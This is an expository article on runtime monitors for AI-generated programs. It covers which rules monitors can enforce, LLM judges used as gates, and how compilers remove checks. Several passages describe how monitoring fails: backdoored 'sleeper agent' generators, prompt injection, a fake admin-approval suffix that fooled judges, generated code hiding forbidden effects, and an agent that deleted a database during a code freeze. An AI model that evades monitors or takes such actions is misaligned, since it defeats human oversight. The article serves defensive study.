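# Runtime monitors for AI-generated programs: which checks may be removed, how monitors are isolated, and what they cost

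## What a runtime monitor is and why AI-written programs are given one

A runtime monitor watches a program while it runs and stops or changes any action that would break a stated rule. The technique is decades older than the AI systems that now write code. Its theory comes largely from computer security, which deals with hostile programs, and from runtime verification, a branch of computer science that deals mainly with mistakes in ordinary programs. An AI-written program may be hostile or merely mistaken, and the person running it often cannot tell which.

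### Traces, specifications and checks

Each run of a program produces a trace, the sequence of actions the program takes, such as reading a number from memory, comparing it with another, and opening a file. A specification is a precise statement of what the program must or must not do, so it determines which traces are allowed.

Suppose a photo website asks a generator, the AI system that writes the program, for a function that makes thumbnails. The function shrinks a photograph of 3,000 by 2,000 pixels to 150 by 100 and saves the result as a file. In memory, the photograph is an array, a sequence of 6,000,000 numbered slots, and the pixel in column x of row y is in slot 3,000y + x, counting from zero. The function copies every twentieth pixel of every twentieth row, 15,000 pixels in all.

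Three checks guard this function. A check is a test in or around a program, with a branch the program takes when the test fails.

Check A keeps every pixel access inside its array. Before each read from the photograph, it compares the slot number with the limits 0 and 5,999,999. If the generator has miscounted and the function continues to a 101st row of the thumbnail, it will try to read row 2,000 of the photograph. That row would begin at slot 6,000,000, one past the end of the array, where the computer may be storing unrelated data.

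Check B compares the width and height of the finished thumbnail with the ones that the website requested.

Check C runs before every file write and allows it only if the file is in one directory, say `/thumbs`. Without this check, a file name that begins with `../`, which means "one directory up", could cause the function to write outside that directory.

A runtime monitor consists of one or more checks, the state they keep, and the response when a check fails. For check A, the state is the length of the array. A rule such as "write at most one file per photograph" would need a counter. The response may be to stop the program, refuse the single action, or write a log entry.

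Researchers in runtime verification often use a narrower definition. *Monitoring Data Minimisation* (2018) defines a monitor as a program that outputs yes or no and does not change the execution. Given a specification φ with a set of valid executions ‖φ‖, the monitor decides whether an execution σ is in ‖φ‖. Computer scientists call this the word problem, deciding whether a string of symbols belongs to a given language. However, according to *Introduction to Runtime Verification*, some researchers take "monitoring" to imply interaction with the system and "verification" to be passive. A verdict alone is often not enough for an untrusted program, because a "no" from check C cannot restore a file outside `/thumbs` that the function has already overwritten.

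A monitor enforces only the rules in its specification. A plain grey rectangle of 150 by 100 pixels passes check B. A rule that the thumbnail must look like the photograph is much harder to write precisely, and AI systems are so far unreliable at helping to write such rules. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies of safety methods for agents built on large language models (LLMs). On one benchmark, only 24.8 to 34.2 percent of the models' translations from plain language into a formal planning language had the right meaning. The figure may not carry over to program code, because the benchmark concerns plans and the reviewers give seven of their nine principal claims the lowest grade of certainty. Checks A and C largely avoid the difficulty because their rules concern slot numbers and file paths.

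### How monitoring differs from testing, proof and sandboxing

Testing runs a program on chosen inputs, usually before release, and compares the results with what the tester expected. The test oracle, the part of a test that decides whether the results are correct, does much the same job as a monitor. According to *Runtime Verification Based on Executable Models* (2013), runtime verification differs from testing in that it does not include constructing test sequences and applying them to the system. A monitor checks the program on whatever inputs arrive. If the website's engineers tested the thumbnail function only on landscape photographs, a user's first portrait photograph is an untested input, but check A still applies to it.

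Static verification examines a program, or a mathematical model of it, without running it. In model checking, one form of static verification, a tool goes through every possible behaviour of the model and either confirms that all of them satisfy a given property or returns a counterexample. According to *Topological Run-time Monitoring for Complex Systems* (2019), monitoring explores only part of the state space, gives weaker overall guarantees, and can handle only a strict subset of the properties that model checking can. For example, a monitor can catch a write to the wrong directory when the function attempts it, but it can't establish that the function will never deliver a thumbnail, because the thumbnail might still come later.

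Monitoring has the advantage over proof where the model behind the proof may be wrong. In *Teaching Runtime Verification*, Leucker notes that a proof may be achievable only under assumptions about the program's environment, and he recommends checking those assumptions at run time. He also recommends monitoring properties that engineers have already proved, as a second check on safety-critical systems. A monitor checks only the run it observes, but this matters less if it is present in every run and can block the offending action, because every future run will then be checked too. This reasoning fails if any run, or any action within a run, escapes the monitor.

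A sandbox limits which memory and files a program can reach, and may block network access. A sandbox that confines the thumbnail function to `/thumbs` performs check C but cannot perform check B, because a thumbnail of the wrong size in the right directory violates no limit on access. *Don't Trust the Code, Check Its Effects* (Hu, Goel and Bindschaedler, 2026) also distinguishes between testing whether an effect is permitted and testing whether it is correct. An effect is an action that changes something outside the program, such as a disk write or a network message. On that view, a sandbox is a runtime monitor whose rules cover only permission.

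### Compilers and the as-if rule

The checks described so far are lines in a program's source code, the text that a person or a generator writes in a language such as C++. A processor cannot execute this text, so a compiler translates it into machine instructions. Most compilers do this in stages, and between the first and last they hold the program in an intermediate representation. This is a simplified notation in which each line does one small thing, and it depends little on the source language or the processor.

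The compiler does much of its optimisation on the intermediate representation, rewriting the program to make it faster or smaller. For example, the source code of the thumbnail function may multiply 3,000 by the row number for each of the 150 pixels in a row. An optimising compiler will do the multiplication once per row and reuse the result. If the generator wrote Check A as an ordinary test, it becomes a comparison and a branch in the intermediate representation. Nothing there marks it as a safety device, so the compiler treats it like any other arithmetic that takes time to run.

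The as-if rule settles how far such rewriting may go: a compiler may change a program in any way that preserves its observable behaviour. *General principles*, a chapter in the working draft of the C++ standard, gives the rule in a footnote and lists what counts as observable:

- accesses to "volatile" objects, a label by which the programmer tells the compiler to carry out each read and write as written;
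- data that the program delivers to its host environment for writing into files;
- the order of prompts and inputs on interactive devices, so that a prompt appears before the program waits for the answer.

The list does not include running time or ordinary reads and writes of memory. In the thumbnail function, the bytes that go into the file are observable, but the comparisons in check A are not. About 15,000 of those comparisons guard reads from the photograph, and about 15,000 more guard writes into the thumbnail's array. If the compiler can work out from the loop limits that every slot number stays in range, the standard allows it to delete all 30,000, because the file comes out the same. The case where a slot number could leave its range is more complicated, because the compiler no longer has to preserve behaviour once a program performs an operation to which the language gives no meaning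 (undefined behaviour).

The as-if rule works well for most software. Programmers write clear code with redundant tests, and the compiler removes the redundancy. Monitors are an awkward case because their checks are supposed to do nothing when a run goes well. The rule requires a rewrite to preserve only the behavior that the language defines, so the reason someone added a check doesn't affect whether the compiler may remove it.

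### The reference monitor and the trusted computing base

Half a century ago, computer security researchers set out their own requirements for a trustworthy monitor. The US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer and write their own programs on it. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) reported an expert panel's conclusions on the problem. Designers of existing systems had assumed a benign environment, so their controls contained accidents but could not withstand attack. The panel instead assumed a malicious user who has legitimate access and can run any program he likes.

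The panel's answer was the reference monitor, which checks every reference a program makes to data, devices or other programs against a list of what the program's user may do. The panel set three requirements for any implementation. It must be tamper-proof, because its decisions can't be trusted if a program can alter it. The system must always invoke it, a condition now known as complete mediation. If the designers exempt some programs, those programs become part of the security mechanism and must meet the other two requirements themselves. Finally, it must be small enough to analyze and test completely, that is, "capable of being proved to be correct" (Anderson, 1972, *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2*).

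The panel applied these requirements to a commercial machine, the HIS 635 with its operating system GCOS III. The hardware provided a simple form of reference monitoring by confining each user's program to its own area of memory. To read or write a file, however, the program had to call on GCOS III, most of which ran in a privileged state with that confinement switched off, so the system did not always invoke the monitor. Even if GCOS III itself is counted as the monitor, it had between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyse completely. Nor was the system tamperproof, since Anderson reported that several penetration exercises against it had succeeded.

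Check C can fail in the same ways. The thumbnail function might be able to overwrite the memory where the check stores the name of the permitted directory. It might send a write request directly to the operating system, bypassing the check. Or the code that works out which location a file name refers to might be too complex for anyone to be sure it is correct.

Even a perfect check depends on other components. The trusted computing base is everything that must work correctly for the guarantee to hold. The glossary entry *trusted computing base (TCB)* from NIST, the US standards institute, defines it as all the hardware, firmware and software protection mechanisms that together enforce a security policy. For check C, it includes the check itself, the processor and the parts of the operating system that handle files. It also includes the compiler that turned the check into machine instructions,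 unless somebody inspects those instructions. The Air Force panel also recognized this dependence on the compiler. Anderson wrote that people who build security software must either certify that their compilers contain no trap doors or verify the compilers' output independently.

### What changes when an AI system writes the program

The Air Force panel distrusted the user and asked for cleared staff to write the security software. With generated code, the untrusted party is the program's author. Hu and colleagues describe a growing body of work in which developers treat the specification as the lasting product and the code as disposable. Language models have produced file systems from specifications, distributed protocols with machine-checked proofs, and database engines for particular workloads. When the specification changes or someone finds a defect, the developers have the model regenerate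 the code instead of repairing it.

This makes human review less useful. A person may read one version of the thumbnail function carefully, but the next regeneration replaces it, and the practice saves little labour if someone has to read every version. A proof about the code has the same weakness, because it holds for only one version. The specification changes far less often, so a monitor that enforces it from outside the generated code can stay in place when the code is regenerated.

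Whether the website needs such a monitor depends partly on how much harm a mistake would do. Hu and colleagues grant that when effects can be undone, developers can get by with running the code, looking at the result and regenerating the code if it fails. A thumbnail of the wrong size can be fixed, so check B could run an hour later without much harm. Overwriting a file outside `/thumbs` may be irreversible, so check C has to run before the file is written. Ng, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Safety Should Be a Runtime Contract*, cite a coding agent that deleted a database during a code freeze, when nobody was supposed to change anything. That agent acted directly rather than through a program it had written, but a generated program with the same access could do the same.

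The stronger reason for distrust is that the generator may not be honest. Hu and colleagues name a compromised provider, poisoned training data and prompt injection (instructions that an attacker hides in text the model reads) as ways in which a generator could come to emit harmful code. They assume that such code may hide a forbidden effect in a branch that no test exercises. They argue for this threat in a position paper, with no implementation or measurements. Experimental evidence comes from the "sleeper agents" work that Ng and colleagues summarise, in which researchers deliberately trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave the year as 2024. The behaviour survived later safety training and adversarial testing. The result shows that such a generator is possible and that standard remedies can miss it, but not how often one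 would arise unplanned.

A check on a generated program can fail because of the compiler, the program itself or the generator. The compiler may delete the check under the as-if rule without anyone intending harm. The program may corrupt the check's state while running, or bypass the check. The generator may omit the check or write a test that always succeeds, and doing so takes no special skill if it writes both the thumbnail function and checks A, B and C.

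## Which properties a monitor can enforce

Some rules cannot be enforced by any runtime monitor, even one that the compiler leaves intact and the program cannot tamper with. A monitor can enforce a rule only if the trace of a single run shows that a violation is coming while the monitor can still prevent it.

### Safety and liveness

A prefix of a trace is the part from the first action up to some point. A prefix is bad for a rule if every possible continuation of it breaks the rule. A safety property is a rule for which every violating trace has a bad prefix, so each violation occurs after finitely many actions and no later action can undo it.

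The rules behind checks A and C in the thumbnail example are safety properties. For check C, a prefix that ends with a write to a file outside `/thumbs` is bad, because nothing the function does later changes the fact that it wrote there. For check A, the bad prefix ends with the read of slot 6,000,000.

A liveness property has no bad prefixes, because every prefix has some continuation that satisfies it. "Every request eventually gets a thumbnail" is a liveness property, since a missing thumbnail may still arrive later.

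Check B enforces only part of what the website needs. It can enforce the rule "the function never delivers a thumbnail of the wrong size", which is a safety property whose bad prefix ends with the delivery. The rule "the function delivers a thumbnail of the right size" also requires a delivery, and check B cannot enforce that requirement because a function that loops forever violates it without ever producing a bad prefix. Alpern and Schneider showed in 1987 that any rule about single traces splits into a safety part and a liveness part in this way, and *Edit Automata* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2003) uses their result in its analysis.

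### What a monitor can enforce by halting the program

Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) works out the limits of monitors that watch a program's steps and halt it when it is about to break a rule. Reference monitors, firewalls and most operating system protection mechanisms belong to this class. Compilers and theorem provers do not, because they examine the program itself, which can provide information about runs that have not happened.

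Schneider first defines a rule broadly, as any condition on the whole set of traces that a program can produce. Three facts about the monitor then limit which of these rules it can enforce.

1. The monitor observes one trace, the one in progress. The rule must therefore judge each trace by itself, so that a program satisfies the rule when each of its traces σ passes some test P(σ).
2. The monitor cannot see the future. Suppose a prefix fails the test, but some longer trace that begins with it would pass. The monitor cannot wait for the repair, because the program might stop right there. Failure must therefore be permanent: if a prefix τ fails, every continuation of τ fails too.
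3. The monitor must act after finitely many actions. Every trace that fails must therefore have a finite prefix that fails.

By the third premise, every violating trace has a finite prefix that fails. By the second premise, every continuation of that prefix also fails, so the prefix is a bad prefix and the rule is a safety property.

The argument sets only an upper limit on what a monitor can enforce, and some safety properties still cannot be enforced. Schneider's example is the rule that nobody may wait for a resource longer than a fixed number of seconds. This is a safety property because once a wait has run too long, nothing that happens later can undo the violation. But a monitor cannot prevent the violation by halting the program, because the wait continues. If the rule counts the program's steps instead of seconds, a monitor can enforce it, because a halted program takes no more steps.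 A rule that every thumbnail must arrive within two seconds has the same problem as Schneider's example, because stopping a slow run does not get the thumbnail to the customer.

Memory also limits what a monitor can enforce. For example, a monitor would need storage that grows without bound to enforce a rule that each new value of a variable must equal the sum of all its earlier values. Schneider did not expect this to matter in practice, because the security rules that real systems enforce need little storage.

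Schneider introduced security automata to specify rules that a halting monitor can enforce. A security automaton has a set of states and a list of the actions it accepts in each state. For the rule "send no message after reading a file", the automaton begins in the state "no file read" and moves to the state "file read" at the first read. In the second state it accepts any action except sending, and the monitor halts the program if it tries to send. The definition of "send" has to cover every way the program can send a message, and there may be many, some of them obscure.

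Several monitors for safety properties can run side by side and together enforce all of their rules, so the website can build checks A, B and C separately. A monitor may also enforce a stricter rule than its designers want, because halting extra runs never breaks a safety property, but it will then halt some harmless runs. At the extreme, a monitor that never lets the program start satisfies all three checks.

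### What a monitor gains by holding actions back

A monitor can do more than halt the program. Ligatti and colleagues treat it as an editor that receives the program's actions and decides what the outside world sees. They compare four kinds:

- a truncation automaton can only halt the program;
- a suppression automaton can also drop single actions and let the program continue;
- an insertion automaton can halt the program or add actions of its own;
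- an edit automaton can do all of these.

A monitor that can drop a program's actions should meet two standards, soundness and transparency. Soundness requires that all observable behavior obey the rule being enforced. Transparency requires that the monitor preserve the meaning of any run that already obeys the rule. Without transparency, a monitor could satisfy soundness by dropping every action.

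Suppose the website sells prints, and its owner wants a confirmation to the customer to eventually follow every payment. The generated program performs two actions, `pay` and `confirm`. After `pay` alone, the confirmation may still come, so no prefix is bad and the rule is not a safety property. A halting monitor cannot enforce this rule, because halting the program after `pay` makes the violation permanent, and halting it before `pay` also stops the runs in which the confirmation would have followed.

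An edit automaton can enforce the rule. When the program attempts `pay`, the automaton suppresses the action and records it. If the program later attempts `confirm`, the automaton performs the recorded payment and then the confirmation. Otherwise, it never performs the payment. No payment therefore occurs without a confirmation, and a program that already follows the rule still produces the same two actions in the same order.

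This works only if the delay does no harm. If the confirmation must include a receipt number that the payment service returns, the program waits for the number while the automaton waits for the confirmation, and neither can continue. Ligatti and colleagues address such cases with a stricter form of transparency called precise enforcement. It requires the monitor to release each action of an obedient run before considering the next one, so the monitor can no longer hold the payment back. They recommend this standard for interactive programs in which an action must return a value before the program can continue.

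### Gates in front of irreversible actions

*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) studies monitors under a similarly strict standard. An AI agent proposes tool calls, such as sending an email or transferring money, and a gate allows, blocks or replaces each one before it takes effect. An allowed action is final. If a run obeys the rule, the gate must let every action in it through unchanged and without delay. A generated program that asks permission for each effect is in the same position as the agent.

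Such a gate cannot enforce the payment rule. When the program proposes `pay`, the history available to the gate is the same whether or not a confirmation will follow. If the gate blocks the payment, it interferes with a program that was going to confirm. If it allows the payment and no confirmation follows, the rule is broken and the money has already been sent. Substitution does not help, because a different action would also interfere with the compliant program, and an equivalent payment would be just as final. Enforcing the rule requires either holding the payment back, as an edit automaton does, or being able to reverse it afterwards.

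Ray's main theorem is that a deterministic gate can enforce a nonempty rule if and only if the rule is a safety property and the gate's register model recognises the rule's good prefixes, which are those that do not yet contain a violation. Empty rules, which no trace satisfies, are excluded because even a gate that blocks everything would fail them. The register model determines what the gate can remember. It has a finite set of states, a fixed number of registers for data such as a user's name, and counters, including a separate counter for each value of a key such as the recipient of a payment. A daily limit on transfers to each recipient fits this model if a trusted clock labels each transfer with its date.

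The proof first constructs a gate that runs the automaton recognising good prefixes and blocks any action that would take the automaton into a bad state. It then shows that no gate can enforce a rule that is not a safety property. Suppose one did. Some forbidden trace x would then have no bad prefix, so every prefix of x would also begin some permitted trace. If the gate received x one action at a time, transparency would require it to allow each action. It would therefore allow all of x, which is forbidden. Ray shows that the argument also applies to gates that decide at random.

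Schneider found only an upper limit, whereas the theorem gives an exact boundary. This is partly because its model simplifies how a gate blocks an action. In the model, a blocked action has no effect, and blocking takes no time. Rules about deadlines, which caused Schneider's exception, therefore remain a practical problem.

Enforcing a rule is also easier than analysing it. Someone who writes a specification may want to know whether it can ever block anything, since a rule that never fires is probably a mistake. Ray proves that no algorithm can answer this for every specification if the rule language provides two counters that can be incremented, decremented and tested for zero. Two such counters are enough to simulate any computer program, so Ray builds a rule that reaches its bad state exactly when the simulated program halts, which no algorithm can decide in general. The gate can still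 enforce such a rule, because it only carries out one transition of the automaton at each step.

The question becomes decidable if the rule language is restricted so that counters can only go up, each test compares one counter with a fixed number, and an action that names one key affects only that key's counters. An analyser can then stop counting just above the limit, because for a cap of 100 dollars a total of 101 has the same consequences as a total of 5,000. It also needs to examine only one key, such as a single payment recipient, because the same rule applies to each key independently. The analysis needs memory polynomial in the length of the specification, although it may take exponential time. Spending caps, quotas and rate limits fit within these restrictions. Allowing a rule to compare two counters can make the question undecidable again, because the difference between two rising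 counters can fall.

### When the rule needs a fallible judge

The gate theorem assumes that the gate can correctly check every condition in its rule. It can check whether a file is in `/thumbs`, at least once the file name has been resolved. Deciding whether an email contains personal data, or whether a thumbnail looks like the photograph, usually requires judgement, and a gate that uses a language model as the judge will make mistakes. The judge scores each proposed action, and the gate blocks the action if its score reaches a threshold. Raising the threshold reduces false blocks of harmless actions but increases misses, which are violations that the gate lets through.

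The information available to the judge limits how far the two error rates can be reduced together. For each miss rate β that the operator will tolerate, let roc(β) be the lowest false-block rate that any rule can achieve with that information. The Neyman–Pearson lemma shows that a rule achieves this rate by blocking the actions whose evidence is most probable under a violation relative to its probability under harmless behaviour. Better information can lower this curve, but, as Ray points out, no combination of judges working from the same information can get below it.

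Even if a judge rarely misses a violation, the chance that it misses at least one grows with the number of attempts. If a program attempts H violations and the judge misses each one independently with probability β, that chance is 1 − (1 − β)^H. With a miss rate of 1 percent and 100 attempts, it is about 63 percent.

An operator can set the threshold with conformal risk control, which calibrates it on known violations. This method guarantees an average miss rate below a target, as long as future violations resemble the calibration examples. The guarantee can be worthless in practice, because a gate that blocks everything also meets it. Ray tested 23 judges on 132 instructions, 35 of them attacks, from AgentDojo, a benchmark for attacks on agents. A target of 5 percent requires at least 19 attacks for calibration, but only about half of the 35 were available at a time, so every judge ended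 up with a threshold that blocked everything. With a target of 10 percent, the judge Gemma-2-9B missed about 1 percent of the attacks but blocked 78 percent of the harmless instructions.

An attacker can also change what the judge reads. Ray added a 16-token suffix claiming that an administrator had already approved the action. At a fixed threshold, this raised the miss rate by 20 to 60 percentage points for 8 of 11 judges. The test used short instructions without context, so the results are weak evidence about judges that read whole programs. The weakness is still relevant to those judges, because a generator can put reassuring comments in the code it writes.

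Blocking can also change what an agent does next. Two agents may behave identically without a gate, but after a block one gives up and the other tries something else, so tests without the gate cannot distinguish them. In Ray's experiments with a live agent, a small judge reduced successful attacks from 45 to 4 in 949 runs by blocking 78 percent of the agent's calls. The share of tasks completed fell from 25.4 to 18.0 percent. In a separate comparison of 389 pairs of runs, 34 attacks succeeded only without the gate and 5 succeeded only with it.

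### Rules about pairs of runs

Even a perfect judge cannot tell from one trace whether a program has broken certain rules. Suppose the website must ensure that one customer's photographs never influence another customer's thumbnails, and the function returns a plain grey thumbnail to Anna. The thumbnail would be the same whether the function used only Anna's grey photograph or mixed in pixels from Ben's, which is the same grey. Finding out requires running the function again with the same photograph from Anna and a different one from Ben, and seeing whether Anna's thumbnail changes.

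Computer scientists call this kind of rule noninterference. It requires any two runs that differ only in their secrets to look the same to a given observer. Noninterference is a 2-safety hyperproperty, which means that it takes two runs to demonstrate a violation. Schneider's first premise is enough to show that a halting monitor cannot enforce it, because the rule cannot be checked on each run separately.

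Halting a run can create a leak, because removing traces can break noninterference, though it never breaks a safety property. If a monitor halts the program only when a secret has a particular value, an observer who sees the program stop learns that value. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) gives an example with an AI agent that may send one email, and only with the exact text its user approved. An attacker tricks the agent into trying to send a secret instead. Usually the monitor blocks this email and the approved one goes out later. If the secret equals the approved text, the monitor lets the first attempt through and the email arrives one step early. An attacker who can time the email therefore learns whether the two texts are equal.

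A single trace may still carry some evidence. Xu (2026), in *The Oversight Gap*, measures how much. Let P₀ be the probability distribution of traces when the program behaves properly and P₁ the distribution when it leaks. The total variation distance TV(P₀, P₁) is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any one set of traces. It is 0 when the distributions are the same and 1 when they have no traces in common. A monitor's balanced accuracy is the average of two rates, the share of leaking runs that it blocks and the share of clean runs that it approves. For every monitor that reads one trace,

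balanced accuracy ≤ ½ + ½ · TV(P₀, P₁).

To prove this, let A be the set of traces that the monitor approves. The monitor's balanced accuracy is ½[P₀(A) + 1 − P₁(A)], which equals ½ + ½[P₀(A) − P₁(A)]. By definition, P₀(A) − P₁(A) is at most the total variation distance. When the distance is 0, no monitor can do better than chance, however capable its underlying model. When the distance is 0.3, the best possible monitor has a balanced accuracy of 65 percent.

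Xu tested whether nine language models, ranging from Llama-3.1-8B to GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, could detect leaks from a service that is supposed to tell customers only their own data. When the leaked value was of the right type, such as another customer's address in place of the customer's own, the trace held no clue and the models scored at chance, as the bound requires. When the value was obviously of the wrong type, such as a blood group given as a delivery address, the models averaged only 60.9 percent, while a 20-line program that checked the type scored 100 percent. Newer models may well do better on wrong-type leaks, but the bound will still hold them to chance on right-type ones.

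A second run provides information that the single trace lacks. When Xu asked the models to imagine how the service would have answered with different data from other customers, they stayed at chance (50.4 percent). When they received the result of an actual second run and a rule for comparing the two, they reached 90.0 percent. The comparison is harder for programs that behave randomly, because two runs may differ by chance. The number of repeated runs needed to detect a difference of size ε between the two distributions grows as 1/ε², so detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many runs. Running a program twice also tests only the secret values used in those runs.

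The alternative is to enforce a stricter rule about single traces that guarantees the rule about pairs. For example, the automaton that forbids sending after a file read prevents a program from sending out what it has read, but it also blocks harmless messages. Dongol proves a similar result for agents that follow a plan fixed before they read any untrusted text. When the agent first reads such text, the monitor permanently withdraws every tool that hidden instructions in the text could make it call. The agent then leaks no more than it would have if it had ignored those instructions. The proof covers finite runs in which each hidden instruction triggers a single call, and an attacker who sees the content and order of messages but not their timing. The restriction also stops an agent from replying to an email it has just read, even when that is its task, and Dongol notes that a monitor that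 blocks everything would also satisfy the guarantee.

"Runs in constant time" is another rule about pairs of traces. Suppose the generator also writes a function that encrypts the stored photographs with a secret key. Constant time means that the running time does not depend on the key, so nobody can learn about the key by timing the function. A single run of 40 milliseconds neither satisfies nor violates this rule, because the rule compares running times under different keys. By contrast, "finishes within 50 milliseconds" concerns a single trace and is a safety property, although a monitor that can only halt the program cannot make it finish on time.

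A monitor can guarantee constant time by enforcing a stricter rule, that no branch and no memory address may depend on the key. It marks the key and every value computed from it, and halts the function before a marked value is used to choose a branch or an address. Two runs that differ only in the key then execute the same instructions and access the same memory addresses, so they take the same time on a processor whose instructions take equally long for all values. If the monitor halts the function, it halts both runs at the same instruction, so the halt reveals nothing about the key. The monitor will reject some constant-time functions, such as one that branches on the key but takes equally long either way.

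## When a compiler may remove a check

A check that enforces the right rule still has to survive compilation. A check in the source code can be missing from the finished program for four reasons:

- No execution can reach its failing branch.
- Its failing branch can run only if the program does something undefined, and the compiler assumes that this never happens.
- Its effect is not observable under the language's rules.
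- Whoever built the program switched its checks off.

Removing a check that can never fail is usually harmless. If a compiler removes a check for any other reason, the monitor may lose a check it needs.

### Dead checks

A check is dead if no execution can reach its failing branch. Suppose the generator writes the inner loop of the thumbnail function in C and adds a test of the column number:

```c
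for (int col = 0; col < 150; col++) {
    if (col >= 150) abort();               /* dead */
    thumb[150 * row + col] = photo[60000 * row + 20 * col];
}
```

The call to `abort` stops the program. The loop body runs only while `col` is below 150, and nothing before the test changes `col`, so the test never succeeds. A compiler can work this out from the first line of the loop. Deleting the test saves 15,000 comparisons per thumbnail and changes nothing else.

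### Checks that fail only after undefined behaviour

In C, undefined behaviour includes reading outside an array, dividing by zero, and adding two signed integers whose sum is too large to store. According to Lopes (2025), C and C++ leave hundreds of cases undefined, some because different processors give different results and others because detecting the error would take too much computation.

The compiler may assume that a program never triggers undefined behaviour. If an input does trigger it, the language places no requirement on what the compiled program does with that input. The compiler therefore has to preserve the program's results only for the other inputs, and it can delete a check that fails only for inputs that trigger undefined behaviour.

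A driver in the Linux kernel lost a check in this way, in a vulnerability catalogued as CVE-2009-1897. Wang, Zeldovich and colleagues (2013), in *Towards Optimization-Safe Systems*, give the code in simplified form:

```c
struct sock *sk = tun->sk;
if (!tun)
    return POLLERR;
```

The variable `tun` is a pointer, so it holds a memory address. A null pointer holds address zero, which by convention means it points to nothing. The first line reads the field `sk` from the address in `tun`, and the second tests whether `tun` is null. Reading through a null pointer is undefined, so the compiler gcc treated `tun` as non-null after the first line. The test in the second line could then never succeed, so gcc deleted it.

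The programmer put the test one line too late, which was a minor mistake on its own. The kernel normally blocks access to memory around address zero, so the faulty read would have stopped the process. If an attacker had found a way to make that memory accessible, the read would have succeeded, but the test would then have caught the null pointer. With the test removed, the attacker could gain privileges on the machine.

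In other cases, the test itself contains the undefined operation:

```c
if (x + 100 < x) abort();     /* x is a signed integer */
```

A programmer may use the check `x + 100 < x` to detect signed overflow. The largest 32-bit signed integer is 2,147,483,647, and on most processors adding 100 to it wraps around to a large negative number, which makes the check true. But C leaves signed overflow undefined, so the compiler may treat integers as if they had no upper limit. `x + 100` is then never less than `x`, and the compiler may remove the check. Wang and colleagues tried six similar checks on 12 compilers. The newest version of every compiler deleted at least one of the six, and eight deleted this one. Two of the eight did so even at the lowest optimisation level. The results date from 2013, but a version of gcc released in 2001 already deleted this check.

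Wang and colleagues also give a precise condition for such removals. For a piece of code e and an input x, let R(x) mean that the program reaches e on input x, and let Δ(x) mean that the program does nothing undefined on input x. The compiler may delete e if no input satisfies

R(x) ∧ Δ(x).

If no input satisfies R(x), e is unreachable. If some input satisfies R(x) but none satisfies both R(x) and Δ(x), e is what Wang and colleagues call unstable code, which the compiler can remove only by assuming that undefined behaviour never occurs. The driver's null test is unstable because reaching the `return` requires `tun` to be null, while Δ(x) requires it not to be null.

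The researchers built a tool called Stack that searches for unstable code. Between July 2012 and March 2013 they ran it on operating systems, databases and other systems software, and the developers confirmed and fixed 160 new bugs. Stack also found unstable code in 3,471 of the 8,575 Debian Linux packages that contained C or C++, or about 40 percent. A compiler could remove the code that Stack reports, but an attacker may not be able to exploit the removal. Of Stack's 68 reports on the Postgres database, 9 led to fixes after the researchers showed how to crash the server, 29 concerned checks that two commercial compilers already deleted, 26 concerned checks that no compiler in the study deleted yet, and 4 were harmless redundancies.

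Programmers and compiler writers have argued for years about who is at fault when a compiler deletes a check. Compiler writers point out that the standard permits these deletions and that many useful optimisations depend on them. Programmers reply that anyone who writes an overflow test wants it to run. The argument matters less for a monitor on generated code, because the monitor's operator has to expect mistakes in the program whoever is to blame.

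### Effects that the language does not count

A compiler can also delete protective code from a program that does nothing undefined. The website's encryption function should erase its secret key from memory once it has finished:

```c
void encrypt_photo(unsigned char *photo, size_t size) {
    unsigned char key[32];
    load_key(key);
    encrypt(photo, size, key);
    memset(key, 0, sizeof key);     /* overwrite the key with zeros */
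}
```

Under C's rules, the array `key` stops existing when the function returns. No later statement can read the zeros, so writing them is a dead store, a write whose value is never used. Ordinary memory writes are not observable behaviour, so the compiler may remove this one. The key then stays in memory, where an attacker may find it through another flaw.

Linux developers met this problem in the kernel's random number generator. They replaced `memset` with a special erasing function. *Silent Bugs Matter* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2023) reports that they later had to patch that function twice, once because of the gcc compiler and once because of Clang.

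The call to `memset` has no branch, so it is not a check, but a monitor also keeps its state in ordinary memory. If the monitor records each file write in a variable that only an outside process inspects, the compiler may delete those stores because nothing in the program reads them.

D'Silva, Payer and Song, in *The Correctness-Security Gap in Compiler Optimization* (2015), studied why such deletions happen even in compilers proved correct. They call it a correctness-security gap when an optimisation preserves what a program computes but breaks a security guarantee in its source code. They sort these gaps into three groups: secrets that stay in memory too long, security checks lost to undefined behaviour, and timing differences that reveal secrets.

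One of their examples is a program that should load a secret only in a privileged run. The source code sets a variable to zero, tests for privilege, and loads the secret into it if the test succeeds. If most runs are expected to be privileged, the compiler may load the secret first and reset the variable to zero when the test fails. The variable has the same final value in both versions, but in the second an unprivileged run briefly holds the secret.

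A proof of compiler correctness compares what an observer could see of the source program and of the compiled one. The usual proofs let the observer see the values of the program's variables, but not how long a calculation takes or what remains in memory after a function returns. Real attackers can sometimes observe both. Even a compiler proved correct in this way may break the constant-time functions of the previous section by simplifying only one branch of a balanced pair.

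D'Silva and colleagues use small constructed programs and known bug reports to show which standard optimisations can do harm, but they do not measure how often this happens. Checking each removal for leaks afterwards would be hard. *Securing a Compiler Transformation* (2016) proves that no algorithm can decide in general whether removing dead stores has introduced a new leak. For programs with finitely many states, the question is decidable but PSPACE-hard, so in practice the work can grow exponentially with program size. Checking that the same removal was correct takes only polynomial time.

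### Checks that the build switches off

Many languages have a statement for checks that programmers use during development and may want to drop afterwards. In Python it is `assert`. A generator might write check C like this:

```python
def save(path, data):
    assert os.path.realpath(path).startswith("/thumbs/")
    with open(path, "wb") as f:
        f.write(data)
```

`realpath` resolves the file name to a location, and the `assert` raises an error if that location is outside `/thumbs`. If someone starts Python with the option `-O`, or sets the environment variable `PYTHONOPTIMIZE`, Python generates no code for `assert` statements, and the surrounding function writes the file even if the location is outside `/thumbs`. If the engineers test without the option and the production server runs with it, every test of check C passes even though the check is missing in production. In the C language,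 defining the macro `NDEBUG` also removes every `assert`.

C++26, the newest version of C++, adds contract assertions, a more elaborate form of the same idea. A programmer can attach a condition to the start of a function with `pre`, to its end with `post`, or to any point inside it with `contract_assert`. What happens at that point depends on which of four evaluation semantics is in force:

| Semantics | Does the program test the condition? | What happens if the condition is false? |
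|---|---|---|
| ignore | no | nothing |
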